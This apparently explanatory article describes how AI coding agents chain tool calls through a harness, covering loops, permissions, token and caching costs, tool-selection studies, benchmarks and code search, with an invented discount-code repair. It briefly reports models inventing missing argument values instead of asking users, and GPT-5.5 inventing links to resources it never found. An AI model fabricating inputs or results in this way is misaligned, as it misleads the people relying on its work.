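# Tool chaining in AI agents: how models read, edit, write and check their work in a browser

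## What a tool-using agent is, and one task followed from start to finish

An AI agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools. It requests one operation, such as searching a folder or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next. The calls made for one task form a chain, so this way of working is called tool chaining. The best-known examples are coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If the owner of an online shop types "the discount code does nothing", such an agent may find the bug in the site's code, edit the code, test the page in a browser and write a short summary of the fix.

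The model alone can do very little of that, because it only takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does the rest. It runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and sets limits. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. People often credit the model with what the harness contributes. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka suspects that a good freely downloadable model would perform about as well as a leading coding product's own model if it had a similar harness, though he calls this speculative.

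### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of the cycle. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each accepts, a few facts about the machine (such as the current folder) and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a structured request giving a tool's name and arguments. The harness runs any tool call, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of calls for a single request.

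Here is one call to a file-reading tool and the result the harness returns, in a trimmed version of the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The file belongs to an imaginary shop.

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "read",
  "input": { "path": "src/pricing.js" }
}
```

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_02",
  "content": "12 export function orderTotal(items, code) {
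              13   const subtotal = sumPrices(items);
              14   const rate = discountRate(code);
              15   return subtotal;
              16 }"
}
```

The identifier matches the result to its request, since a model can make several calls at once. A failed call returns a result in the same format, with an error flag and a message describing the problem, such as a missing required argument. Claude, Anthropic's model, usually then corrects the request and retries two or three times before giving up.

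Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model gets a description of what the tool accepts and, later, a result, but it doesn't receive the tool's code. The transcript (the full record of messages, calls and results) is therefore nearly all the information the model has about this particular project. If the harness returns only the first part of a long file, the model bases its next call on that part.

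The harness can also refuse a request. According to Raschka, before a typical harness runs anything, it checks whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve, and whether the file is inside the project folder.

The model mostly decides when to stop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that ends a run when the model answers without a tool call or calls a special "done" tool. It also ends the run when its allowance for error recovery runs out or when it reaches a maximum number of cycles. Before accepting that the model has finished, OpenDev checks for unfinished items on the agent's task list and unread messages from the user, but the basic loop doesn't test whether the task is actually done.

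### The tools

Names vary between harnesses, but an agent that repairs web pages needs about six kinds of tool.

| Tool | What comes back | Observes or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Names of matching files, or the matching lines with line numbers | Observes |
| Read | A file's text with line numbers, or the picture if the file is an image | Observes |
| Edit | Confirmation that one passage has replaced another, or an error | Changes a file |
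| Write | Confirmation of a new or overwritten file | Changes a file |
| Shell | Whatever the command prints, and whether it failed | Depends on the command |
| Browser | Page text, screenshots, error messages from the page | Looking changes nothing; pressing a button may |

Some agents apply different rules to tools that only observe and tools that make changes. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, searching and reading inside the project folder need no permission, while editing, writing and most shell commands do. The permission rules follow this distinction only roughly, since fetching a web page needs permission even though it changes nothing in the project, and a built-in set of harmless shell commands runs without asking. Bui's OpenDev uses the same distinction to schedule work. It runs up to five read-only calls at the same time but makes changes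 one at a time, which is sensible when two simultaneous edits could overwrite each other.

Users can add tools of their own, most often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to a model's harness. Anthropic released it at the end of 2024, according to Civic's *From claws to fingers*, a company blog post on the history of tool use. A separate program, the MCP server, offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments, and the harness adds them to the list in the prompt. In Bolin's example, a weather server's forecast tool appears in that list beside Codex's own shell and planning tools. The tools look alike to the model, but the sandbox that restricts Codex's shell does not cover MCP tools, which have to supply their own safeguards.

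A shell, a text interface for running programs, could do most of the file work in the table, since ordinary commands can search folders, print files and rewrite them. The main reason to keep separate file tools, given in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), is that a shell command reaches the harness as a single string of text, whether it lists a folder or deletes it. An edit tool has named arguments, so the harness can show the user the change, ask about that particular file, log the action, or block the edit if the file has changed since the model last read it. Training is another reason. Anthropic publishes fixed definitions for its shell, editor and browser tools, has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with them, and reports that Claude calls them more reliably than home-made equivalents.

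It is much less clear whether separate file tools lead to better finished work. In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, Schmid (2026) compared a harness that had only a shell and a media viewer with one that had separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching. On the same coding tasks, the shell version did as well or better. Schmid gives no scores, so the size of any advantage is unknown, but the result deserves some weight because Schmid had argued the opposite a few months before. The shell version's harness still shortens long output and controls access to files and destructive commands, so the comparison counts against the separate tools, not these protections. For plain file work, separate tools now seem to be more useful for controlling an agent than for making it more capable. Schmid makes an exception for the browser, because shell output is text and cannot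 carry a screenshot, whereas a browser tool can click, wait for the page to settle and return a picture in a single call.

### An invented example: the discount code that does nothing

Suppose a shop's cart page shows a total of $50.00. A customer enters the code SAVE10, which should take 10% off, but the total doesn't change. The owner passes the complaint to an agent. This example is invented, but the tool calls in it are ordinary.

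1. The agent searches the project for "discount". The result lists `src/pricing.js`, which calculates order totals, and `cart.html`, where the input field has the name `discount-code`. There are now two places to look.
2. It reads `src/pricing.js` and gets the lines printed earlier. The function looks up the discount rate and then returns the subtotal without using it, which would explain the complaint.
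3. It edits line 15, replacing `return subtotal;` with `return subtotal * (1 - rate);`. The result confirms that the file has changed. It carries no information about whether the shop works.
4. It writes a small test file: a $50 order with SAVE10 should come to $45. The result confirms that the file exists.
5. It runs the test in the shell, and the test passes. The calculation is right, at least for this one case.
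6. It opens the cart page in the browser. The result shows the $50.00 total, a field labelled "Discount code" and a button labelled "Apply", and the next call needs those labels.
7. It types SAVE10 and presses the button. The total is still $50.00. Since the calculation works by itself, the remaining fault probably lies between the button and the calculation.
8. It reads the browser's console, the log where a page's scripts record their errors. There is one entry: line 31 of `checkout.js` tried to read the value of a field that does not exist. The script stops there and never reaches the repaired function.
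9. It reads `src/checkout.js`. Line 31 looks for a field named `promo-code`, but the search in call 1 showed the name `discount-code`. The word "discount" appears nowhere in this file, so the search had missed it.
10. It edits the name on line 31, and the result confirms the change.
11. It reloads the page, enters the code and presses the button, all in one call now that the labels are known. The total is $45.00 and the console is empty.
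12. It produces a message with no tool call. The message describes the two faults, the two edits, the new test and the final check in the browser. The harness passes it to the owner and the loop ends.

The task took twelve model calls and eleven tool calls. The page had two faults, and either one was enough to keep the total at $50.00. If the agent had stopped after call 5, the loop would have ended just as it did after the full repair. The agent could have reported a plausible diagnosis, a sensible edit and a passing test, but the total would still have been wrong.

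The sequence of calls also depended on what the agent found. The agent made calls 8 to 11 only because call 7 showed the wrong total, and at call 9 it used a detail from call 1, still in the transcript, to make sense of line 31. In a fixed workflow, where people set the order of the calls in advance, someone would have had to foresee this kind of failure and write a branch for it.

### What the chain costs

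Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted to whole numbers. In *How coding agents work*, Willison shows that the phrase "the cat sat on the", with a space at the end, becomes six tokens. Providers charge by the token. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to send the entire conversation again each time.

Say that the shop task starts with a prompt of 5,000 tokens and that every step adds 1,500, counting both the model's request and the tool's result. Call 1 processes 5,000 input tokens, call 2 processes 6,500, and call 12 processes 21,500. Without any caching, the total is

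12 × 5,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 11) = 60,000 + 99,000 = 159,000 input tokens,

although the final prompt is only 21,500 tokens long. In general, a chain of *n* calls that starts at *S* tokens and adds *a* per step processes *nS* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2. The last term grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Twenty-four calls at the same rate would process 534,000 tokens, more than three times as many for twice the number of calls.

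A long result also adds more tokens to process the earlier it arrives. Claude Code puts up to roughly 30,000 characters of a successful command's output directly into the conversation, or about 7,500 tokens at the usual estimate of four characters per token. If that much output arrives after call 1, eleven later calls process it, for a total of about 82,500 tokens, compared with about 7,500 if it arrives after call 11 and only one call processes it.

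Prompt caching removes most of the expense. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation for the shared part and process only what follows. Bolin explains that the cost of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of the square of its length. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens for five minutes and, on most of its models, a tenth of the normal price to read them back. In the shop example, the provider stores 21,500 tokens once and reads 137,500 from the cache. That costs as much as 40,625 ordinary input tokens, about a quarter of the uncached bill. On Claude Opus 5.5, cache reads cost a twentieth of the normal price, which lowers the total to 33,750. Generated text costs extra in every case.

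The saving depends on keeping the start of the prompt unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cached text begins with the tool list, followed by the standing instructions and then the messages, so a change to the tool list invalidates the cache for everything after it. An early version of Codex lost cached work because it listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order. When something like the working folder changes, Codex now adds a new message instead of editing the old one. The five-minute cache lifetime is counted from the start of a request, so a six-minute test suite will outlast the cache unless the developer has paid more for the one-hour version.

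Caching makes a long conversation cheaper to process, but the conversation still takes up the same space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. A long chain of tool calls can fill that window. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction. The model then works from a condensed version of the earlier results, which may omit details such as the field name in call 1.

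### Where the design came from

The loop goes back to *ReAct*, which Yao and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a language model a few worked examples and had it alternate written reasoning with actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia article, adding each observation to the prompt before the next step. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model to use tools instead of relying on examples in the prompt. The model inserted trial calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. Because it learned each call separately, Toolformer could not chain tools by feeding one tool's output into another. Later in 2023 OpenAI added structured tool calls to its developer interface, and by 2024 systems such as SWE-agent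 were running the full loop on real software projects. Developers have since trained models on whole runs of tool use, as Anthropic has done with its shell, editor and browser tools. Bui's OpenDev is still built around the ReAct cycle, but it adds an optional stage in which the model reasons with no tools in view, because Bui thinks a list of tools in the prompt pushes a model to act before it has thought enough.

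## Choosing the next tool

Each time round the loop, the model either calls a tool, in which case it must also supply the arguments, or stops and answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write this decision as

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, *h*ₜ is the history (the request and every call and result so far), and *m*ₜ is any memory the agent keeps, such as a running summary. π is the model, which gives every possible action a probability. The "~" means the action is sampled from those probabilities, so the same history can lead to different calls on different runs.

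The model writes a tool call one token at a time, as it writes any other text. The history and the tool list make some continuations far more likely than others. In the shop example, once the search has returned `src/pricing.js`, a read call with that path is an obvious continuation.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) showed in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* that the name of a single field can change which tool a model picks. They offered five models two email tools that differed only in the name of one field. When one tool had `to` and the other had `recipient_id`, the models picked the `recipient_id` tool in only 1–10% of trials. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, they picked that tool in 35–51%. The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests either, so the models were not just matching words. They probably avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an account number,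 while the requests gave email addresses. When a request asked for a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second in the list. The models were therefore comparing the tools' arguments with the request as they chose.

Models also fill in missing information by predicting it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2024 test, NoisyToolBench, in which requests left out values that the tools required. The models tended to invent plausible values instead of asking the user.

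### How training shapes the choice

Developers can train a model to imitate recordings of good runs. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and a program scores each attempt. Xu and colleagues give the general aim as maximising the average of

task reward − λ × cost

where the cost may count calls, time or fees, and λ sets how much the cost matters. With λ at zero, the model has no incentive to avoid a useless call.

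Suppose a model attempts the discount-code repair eight times, and three runs end with the right total. Training then makes the calls in those three runs more likely and the calls in the other five less likely. Because one score covers a whole run, training discourages a sensible search at the start even if the run failed because of its last edit. This partly averages out over many tasks, since sensible searches turn up more often in successful runs. But *ToolRL*, a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues, found that rewarding only the final outcome gives too little signal to improve tool choice. Some developers therefore reward the intermediate steps as well. AutoTraj, the method in *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), repairs and rewards whole sequences of reasoning and calls, and it produced less repetitive runs.

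*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at Meta that trains a small program to decide how many tools to show an agent, without changing the agent itself. A search method first ranks the tools by how well they fit the request. The program then goes down the ranking one tool at a time and decides whether to stop or continue. If the right tool is in the list when it stops, the program receives a reward of log₂(*N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of tools available and *K* the number shown. Otherwise it receives nothing. With 500 tools, the reward for success is about 7 points with a list of three and about 2 with a list of 100, because a long list would often contain the right tool by luck. A small fixed amount is also subtracted for each further step.

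On a set of 370 tools, the trained program included the right one for 90.3% of requests while showing 7.4 tools on average. Always showing 50 tools raised this only to 90.8%. But when Repantis and colleagues used a better ranking method, the program learned to stop after 1.4 tools and included the right one only 85.0% of the time. A fixed list of five would have reached 97.5%. An agent trained with too large a penalty on tool calls could plausibly also stop searching too early.

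### Calls that must wait and calls that can run together

Some calls need the output of an earlier one. Suppose the shop's agent already knows which three files matter:

```
read src/pricing.js   ──┐
read cart.html        ──┼──>  edit src/checkout.js
read src/checkout.js  ──┘
```

An arrow means the later call uses the earlier call's result. The edit needs the field name from `cart.html` and the exact line from `src/checkout.js`, and the agent reads `src/pricing.js` to confirm the calculation before it changes anything. None of the three reads depends on another, so the model can request them all at once.

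Say that each pass through the model takes 3 seconds and each file operation 0.2 seconds.

- One call at a time: 4 × 3 + 4 × 0.2 = 12.8 seconds
- Three reads together, then the edit: 2 × 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.4 seconds

The time halves, and 6 of the 6.4 seconds saved come from making two fewer model passes. Reading the files simultaneously saves only 0.4 seconds. These timings are invented, but Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* puts a model pass at hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, so the model will usually be the slow part of file work. Running tools simultaneously saves much more time when the tools are slow, such as three one-minute test suites. Input tokens also halve, from 29,000 over four passes to 14,500 over two, at the earlier rate of 5,000 to start and 1,500 per call, before any caching.

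The agent can make this saving only when it knows in advance what it needs. In the original shop task, it didn't learn that `src/checkout.js` mattered until call 8.

Models also miss chances to group calls. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 written lessons drawn from its earlier runs. On one task, the model made 16 calls and covered 80% of the required tools whether the lessons came from its failures or its successes. It took ten turns with the lessons from failures and five with the lessons from successes.

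### TRAJECT-Bench

Most tests of tool use score only the final answer, which a model may get right from general knowledge after calling the wrong tool. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also compares the model's tool calls with a reference list. It uses 1,228 working tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for programming interfaces, in ten fields such as travel, finance and music. The requests typically need three to ten or more tools. The dataset's table adds up to 5,870 requests, although the text gives 5,670.

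The calls are independent in 4,000 of the requests. Half of these use plain wording ("sort hotels by review score") and half ask for the same calls indirectly ("hotels with good record"). The other 1,870 are chains in which each tool's output supplies an argument for a later one. To build them, He and colleagues drew a graph connecting their tools, like the one above, and wrote sequences that follow its arrows. Some are contrived, such as a seven-step chain that goes from a diversity-training resource through a TED talk to a Turkish dictionary.

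The table shows the share of requests for which each model named exactly the right tools, with the share of correct final answers in brackets. Each model received all the tools in the relevant field and wrote all its calls at once.

| Model | Independent, plain | Independent, indirect | Dependent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% (90.5%) | 44.5% (51.7%) | 81.9% (81.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% (91.1%) | 44.2% (49.8%) | 80.7% (84.8%) |
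| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% (89.8%) | 44.0% (47.9%) | 82.4% (79.1%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3% (88.9%) | 43.9% (45.8%) | 82.5% (82.3%) |
| o4-mini | 82.3% (86.3%) | 37.6% (47.2%) | 78.9% (76.1%) |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% (90.2%) | 32.1% (44.8%) | 82.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% (78.2%) | 21.6% (26.3%) | 61.3% (65.2%) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 65.2% (72.6%) | 17.4% (38.7%) | 53.8% (65.3%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% (83.4%) | 15.5% (38.0%) | 69.3% (67.7%) |
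| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% (71.4%) | 13.5% (24.6%) | 58.3% (57.3%) |

The best models had far more trouble working out which tools an indirect request called for than handling calls that depended on each other. Their scores fell by about 40 points when the request became indirect, but by at most about four when the calls formed a chain.

He and colleagues plot exact matches against the number of tools. They report that every model did worse with more tools, with the steepest drop between three and five. Claude 4 and DeepSeek held up best, while o4-mini and Kimi K2 fell sharply beyond seven. He and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the step from short to middling lengths. That seems too strong, because the curves cover the plain and indirect versions, which exist only for independent calls. They therefore measure how many tools a request needs, not how long a chain of dependent steps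 is. A constant error rate per tool would also produce the steepest drop at the start. At a 10% rate, exact matches would fall from 73% at three tools to 59% at five and 48% at seven.

Models failed in several ways. They confused similar tools, such as using Airbnb's list of amenities for a request about hotels. They also ignored tools' arguments. One model, asked for airports in France, chose a tool that returns every airport and has no country setting. Some calls were redundant, such as fetching all the world's airport codes for a question about Zurich. Models also often misread the intent of indirect requests and picked irrelevant tools. Kimi K2 made far fewer errors over arguments, which He and colleagues attribute to its training on tool use.

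Some of the benchmark's marking is doubtful. One request is for "a quick read on recent air pollution", and the benchmark counts current pollution data as wrong and historical data as right. Another, indirect request is for guest feedback from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator". Its reference answer is a Priceline call for hotel 700022612, but the request doesn't include that number. The scores on indirect requests probably understate what the models could do.

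All ten models date from 2025. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, from November 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 68.1% of the indirect requests correctly, or 73.2% with lessons from its successes and failures. These figures are not comparable with the table, because the agent worked step by step, could retry failed calls and had to search for its tools. Without the lessons, GPT-5.5 found 75.2% of the required tools and called 68.0% of the required tools, and it completed 66.0% of the required calls with the right arguments. Most of the shortfall came from tools it didn't find. These figures leave out some errors because the agent could retry, and only about half of its task-relevant calls matched a required one.

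### Planning ahead or deciding step by step

The scores in the table come from plans in which the model wrote a placeholder wherever a call needed an earlier result. He and colleagues also ran the two Claude models step by step, using the ReAct pattern with the same tools. On dependent chains, Claude 4's share of correct answers rose from 81.3% to 84.2% and Claude 3.7's from 57.3% to 63.4%. On indirect independent requests, Claude 3.7 improved from 24.6% to 30.7%, but Claude 4 fell from 51.7% to 41.8%, even though it picked exactly the right tools slightly more often. The figures for correct answers therefore do not support the paper's description of ReAct's benefit as consistent.

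Working step by step helps when a later call depends on what an earlier one returns. It helps modestly when the chain is predictable, but debugging depends much more on working this way, as in calls 8 to 11 of the shop repair. Planning the calls in advance works better when the request already contains every input. The agent can then send independent calls together, and a person can review the plan before anything runs.

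Xu and colleagues object that stepwise traces rule out parallel calls and let early mistakes accumulate. The first objection applies to the original ReAct pattern but much less to current harnesses, which accept several calls from one model pass. Systems can also combine the two approaches. In the conference version of *TRAJECT-Bench*, one agent plans and several others carry out the plan, each with its own group of tools. This arrangement raised the share of indirect travel requests that Claude 4 got right from 43.6% to 46.2%, or about five more out of 200. ADaPT, which Xu and colleagues survey, works step by step and breaks a task into planned parts only when a step fails. That seems a sensible default for repair work, where most steps are routine.

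### What a long tool list costs

Every tool definition in the prompt takes up context before the user types anything. In Anthropic's example, five MCP servers with 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens. The number of tools is a poor predictor of token use, since Slack's 11 tools take 21,000 tokens and GitHub's 35 take 26,000. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's full set of definitions takes 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window.

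According to Anthropic, models also get worse at choosing tools once more than 30 to 50 are loaded. In the Meta study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from the trained program's short lists and 87.1% of the time from a fixed list of five. When the right tool was in the list but not at the top, the gap widened to 76.8% versus 60.9%.

The usual remedy is tool search. The prompt contains a search tool and a few common tools, and the harness loads other definitions only when the model searches for them. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool sets, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 suggests that better models are less hindered by long tool lists, but tool search saves them just as much context.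 The harness adds the extra definitions later in the conversation, so the cached prompt remains usable.

A search can also miss the tool the agent needs. When He and colleagues searched once, using the wording of an indirect request, they retrieved only about half of the required tools. Claude 4, working step by step, then chose exactly the right set 3.1% of the time. When they searched again before every step, it did so 47.2% of the time, about as often as when it could see every tool in the field. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* describes a request for a fact about the number 42, some diversity resources and an example sentence for "excellent". Without lessons from earlier runs, GPT-5.5 made one broad search, found only a dictionary and invented links to the resources. With those lessons, it searched separately for each part and found tools for all three.

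Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded at all times. *TRACER* (2026) reports usage figures that mostly support this. In one set of 46 tools, four accounted for half of all calls, although in another benchmark it took 17 tools to reach half. With fewer than about ten tools, tool search adds a step and brings little benefit, so the shop's agent, with its six kinds of tool, doesn't need it.

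Loading a tool doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested agents that could either click through a program's screens or call its MCP tools. Even the reasoning model called a tool on fewer than one in four of the tasks where one was available.

### Names, descriptions and error messages

The best evidence on how to write a tool definition comes from Li and colleagues, who changed one feature at a time. Of the features they tested, the arguments had the largest effect. Where an effect was statistically clear, the median change to the arguments multiplied the odds of selection by about 46, compared with about 4 for the server's name. Models chose tools with separate fields, such as `owner` and `repo`, more often than tools that combined them in a single field. Descriptions that explained the arguments also raised the odds of selection. Changing the tool's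 name had weak and inconsistent effects. When only the names differed, models often chose whichever tool came first, so any comparison of tools should vary their order.

Every tool in those trials could do the job, so the results measure preference rather than error. The models also ran with little or no reasoning. The results seem to conflict with the finding of He and colleagues that models overlook arguments. The two studies may differ because Li and colleagues used 2026 models and offered at most five tools at a time, while each field in TRAJECT-Bench has between 70 and 258 tools.

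A field's name should match what the field holds. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends `user_id` over `user` as a field name, which seems to conflict with the `recipient_id` result, but both fit this rule. A name ending in `_id` is misleading if the tool takes an email address.

Names matter more when a model has nothing else to tell two tools apart. Anthropic reports that wrong choices are common between pairs such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, and suggests prefixes that show the service, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`. Whether a prefix or a suffix works better varies by model. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found repeated tool names in 73% of cases, and thousands of tools whose descriptions were wrong about their arguments or didn't say what they return. In its controlled tests, faults in describing what a tool does shifted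 selection by 11.6%, and inaccuracies shifted it by 8.8%.

When a tool takes complicated arguments, a few sample calls in its definition seem worth the extra tokens. In Anthropic's internal tests, they raised accuracy from 72% to 90% by showing conventions, such as date formats, that a list of field types can't express. A tool's description can also correct a specific behavior. Claude used to add "2025" to its web searches needlessly, and Anthropic fixed this by rewording the search tool's description.

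The advice on error messages is plausible but has less evidence to support it. Anthropic recommends replacing error codes with messages that explain what was wrong and show a valid input, but it gives no measurements. GPT-5.5 made many failed calls on TRAJECT-Bench in a setup that returned only a general failure message, but the experiment did not test specific messages for comparison.

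## Finding and reading the right files

An agent that receives a complaint about an unfamiliar project has seen none of its code. Before it edits anything, it has to find a few relevant passages among what may be thousands of files. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. List the folders, or search for a word from the request, such as "discount".
2. Open the part of a file around a promising match.
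3. Follow references in both directions, to the functions this code calls and to the places that call it.
4. Stop when one sentence can state the change: which file, what the code does now and what it should do.

The agent in the shop repair skipped step 3 and found `src/checkout.js` only after the browser check failed. That file calls `orderTotal`, so a search for the function's name would have found it before the first edit.

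### Searching by text, meaning and structure

Text search, usually with the `grep` command or a faster equivalent, returns every line that contains a given string or pattern. It needs no preparation and always reflects the current files. Most coding agents rely on it, and it is hard to beat. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Codex, which searches text, with LocAgent, which follows a graph of how a project's functions and classes are related. They used 274 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. In 83.2% of tasks, Codex's top five guesses included every function that needed changing, compared with 59.5% for LocAgent.

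Text search depends on guessing the right word, and an empty result can mislead the agent. *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)*, from the team behind Amazon's coding agent Kiro, reports that over a quarter of the agent's `grep` searches used an incorrect pattern and failed without an error. Each failure added about five turns. Adding one line to the tool's description cut the share of incorrect patterns from 26.1% to 0.3%.

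Semantic search finds code by meaning rather than exact wording. Software splits the project into chunks and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A query is converted the same way and returns the chunks with the most similar numbers. In an example from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a search for where a project handles authentication finds `middleware/session.ts`, which never uses the word "authentication". According to *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), chunk boundaries can split related code, and the index offers only approximate matches, while following a class to its parent requires an exact name.

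Adding semantic search seems to help agents answer questions about code more than it helps them finish work. Cursor reports 12.5% higher accuracy on such questions when agents have both semantic search and `grep` than when they have `grep` alone. AI Engineer recounts that in Cursor's separate test with users, people with projects of at least 1,000 files kept only 2.6% more of the agent's code when it had semantic search. That average includes many requests that had little use for semantic search, so the gains on the others may be larger. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks finished 2% faster, with no change in quality. Small models may benefit more. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), they found the right files more accurately with semantic search at every stage of training, although one of them was better at finding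 exact functions and classes with `grep`. An agent should therefore use text search when it knows a name and semantic search when it knows only what the code does.

The harness can matter as much as the search method. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared `grep` with semantic search on questions about long chat histories, not code. `grep` scored higher in all ten pairings of model and harness when results went straight into the conversation. When the harness saved the results to a file for the agent to open, semantic search scored higher in five of the ten. With `grep`, Codex running GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when only the delivery of the results changed.

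Structural search uses the grammar of the programming language. Bui's OpenDev has tools that find a function's definition and every reference to it across files. They rely on language servers, the programs behind "go to definition" in code editors, and can distinguish a call to a function from a variable with the same name. These tools suit step 3 well, but agents may not use them. When Lin and colleagues gave Codex an optional tool for tracing calls in a 20-task pilot, it mostly kept using `grep`.

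They then added the same information to the code as comments, such as a "used by" line above each function, so that ordinary text searches would return it. This raised the share of tasks in which the top five guesses covered every relevant function by 2.2 points. It also saved 1.6 rounds of interaction per task and roughly halved the variation between repeated runs, but used about 10% more input tokens.

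SWE-bench results probably make searching look easier than it is in a private project, because models have often seen the benchmark's public projects in training. When *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) disguised the projects, scores fell by 6.0–14.4% and agents spent more of their actions exploring.

### Whole files and windows

Once a search has found a file, the agent can read all of it or only a window of lines. At four characters per token, a file with 2,000 lines of 40 characters each is 20,000 tokens, while a 100-line window is 1,000. If the shop's agent reads the file at call 2, ten later calls process the result. The last column uses the same cache prices as the earlier shop calculation.

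| Read | Tokens added | Input over ten calls | Equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 20,000 | 200,000 | 43,000 |
| 100-line window | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,150 |

The whole shop repair used 159,000 input tokens, or the equivalent of 40,625 with caching, so this one read would more than double the bill either way. Reading a window saves money only if the agent chooses it well, because each further window requires another pass through the model. In practice, agents read both windows and whole files. nilenso's *Reference Tables* list about 6,000 line-range reads and 3,100 whole-file reads by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. For GPT-5, they list about 6,000 line-range reads and 5,000 whole-file reads.

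An agent that reads only a few lines of a file can miss something those lines depend on. In the shop repair, the agent saw five lines of `pricing.js`, including a call to `discountRate(code)`, but not the function itself. Its edit, `subtotal * (1 - rate)`, assumed that the function returns 0.10 for a 10% discount. If the function had returned 10, the $50 order would have come to −$450. The test at call 5 would have caught this error, but the agent could have avoided it by reading `discountRate` first. Imports and settings at the top of a file are just as easy to miss.

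An agent that asks for a whole file may not get all of it. OpenDev's read tool allows 2,000 lines by default, but if the text exceeds 30,000 characters, it returns only the first and last 10,000, with a marker between them. For the file above, the agent would get about 250 lines from each end and miss the 1,500 in the middle. It is safer to read small files whole and, in large files, to read the imports and the complete function around each match.

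### SWE-agent's interface experiments

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested how much the design of such tools affects results. Their search tool listed at most 50 matches and prompted the model for a narrower query if there were more. Their file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, along with the number of lines hidden above and below. Their editor replaced a range of lines, displayed the result and discarded any edit that introduced a serious syntax error. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of 300 SWE-bench tasks with this interface and 11.0% with a plain shell. They then changed one part of the interface at a time.

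| Part changed | Variant | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full interface | 18.0% |
| Search | No search tool | 15.7% |
| Search | Matches shown one by one | 12.0% |
| File viewer | 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer | Whole file | 12.7% |
| Editor | No syntax check | 15.0% |
| Editor | Shell commands only | 10.3% |

Showing search matches one at a time was worse than having no search tool, because the agent tended to step through every match until it ran out of money or context. The syntax check helped because failed edits tended to come in a row. An edit attempt had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

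Each percentage point is three tasks, so the search tool's advantage over having no search tool is only seven tasks and could be chance. The editor's advantage over shell commands is 23 tasks, which is less likely to be chance.

The advantage over a plain shell seems to have shrunk since then. In *ContextBench* (2026), GPT-5 solved 49.0% of 500 tasks with SWE-agent and 47.2% with mini-SWE-agent, which uses only shell commands. The tasks differ from the 2024 ones, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but Schmid's comparison of harnesses supports the same conclusion. File windows have grown from SWE-agent's 100 lines to OpenDev's default of 2,000. The 2024 numbers are a poor guide to the best window size for a current model.

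### CodeStruct: reading and editing by name

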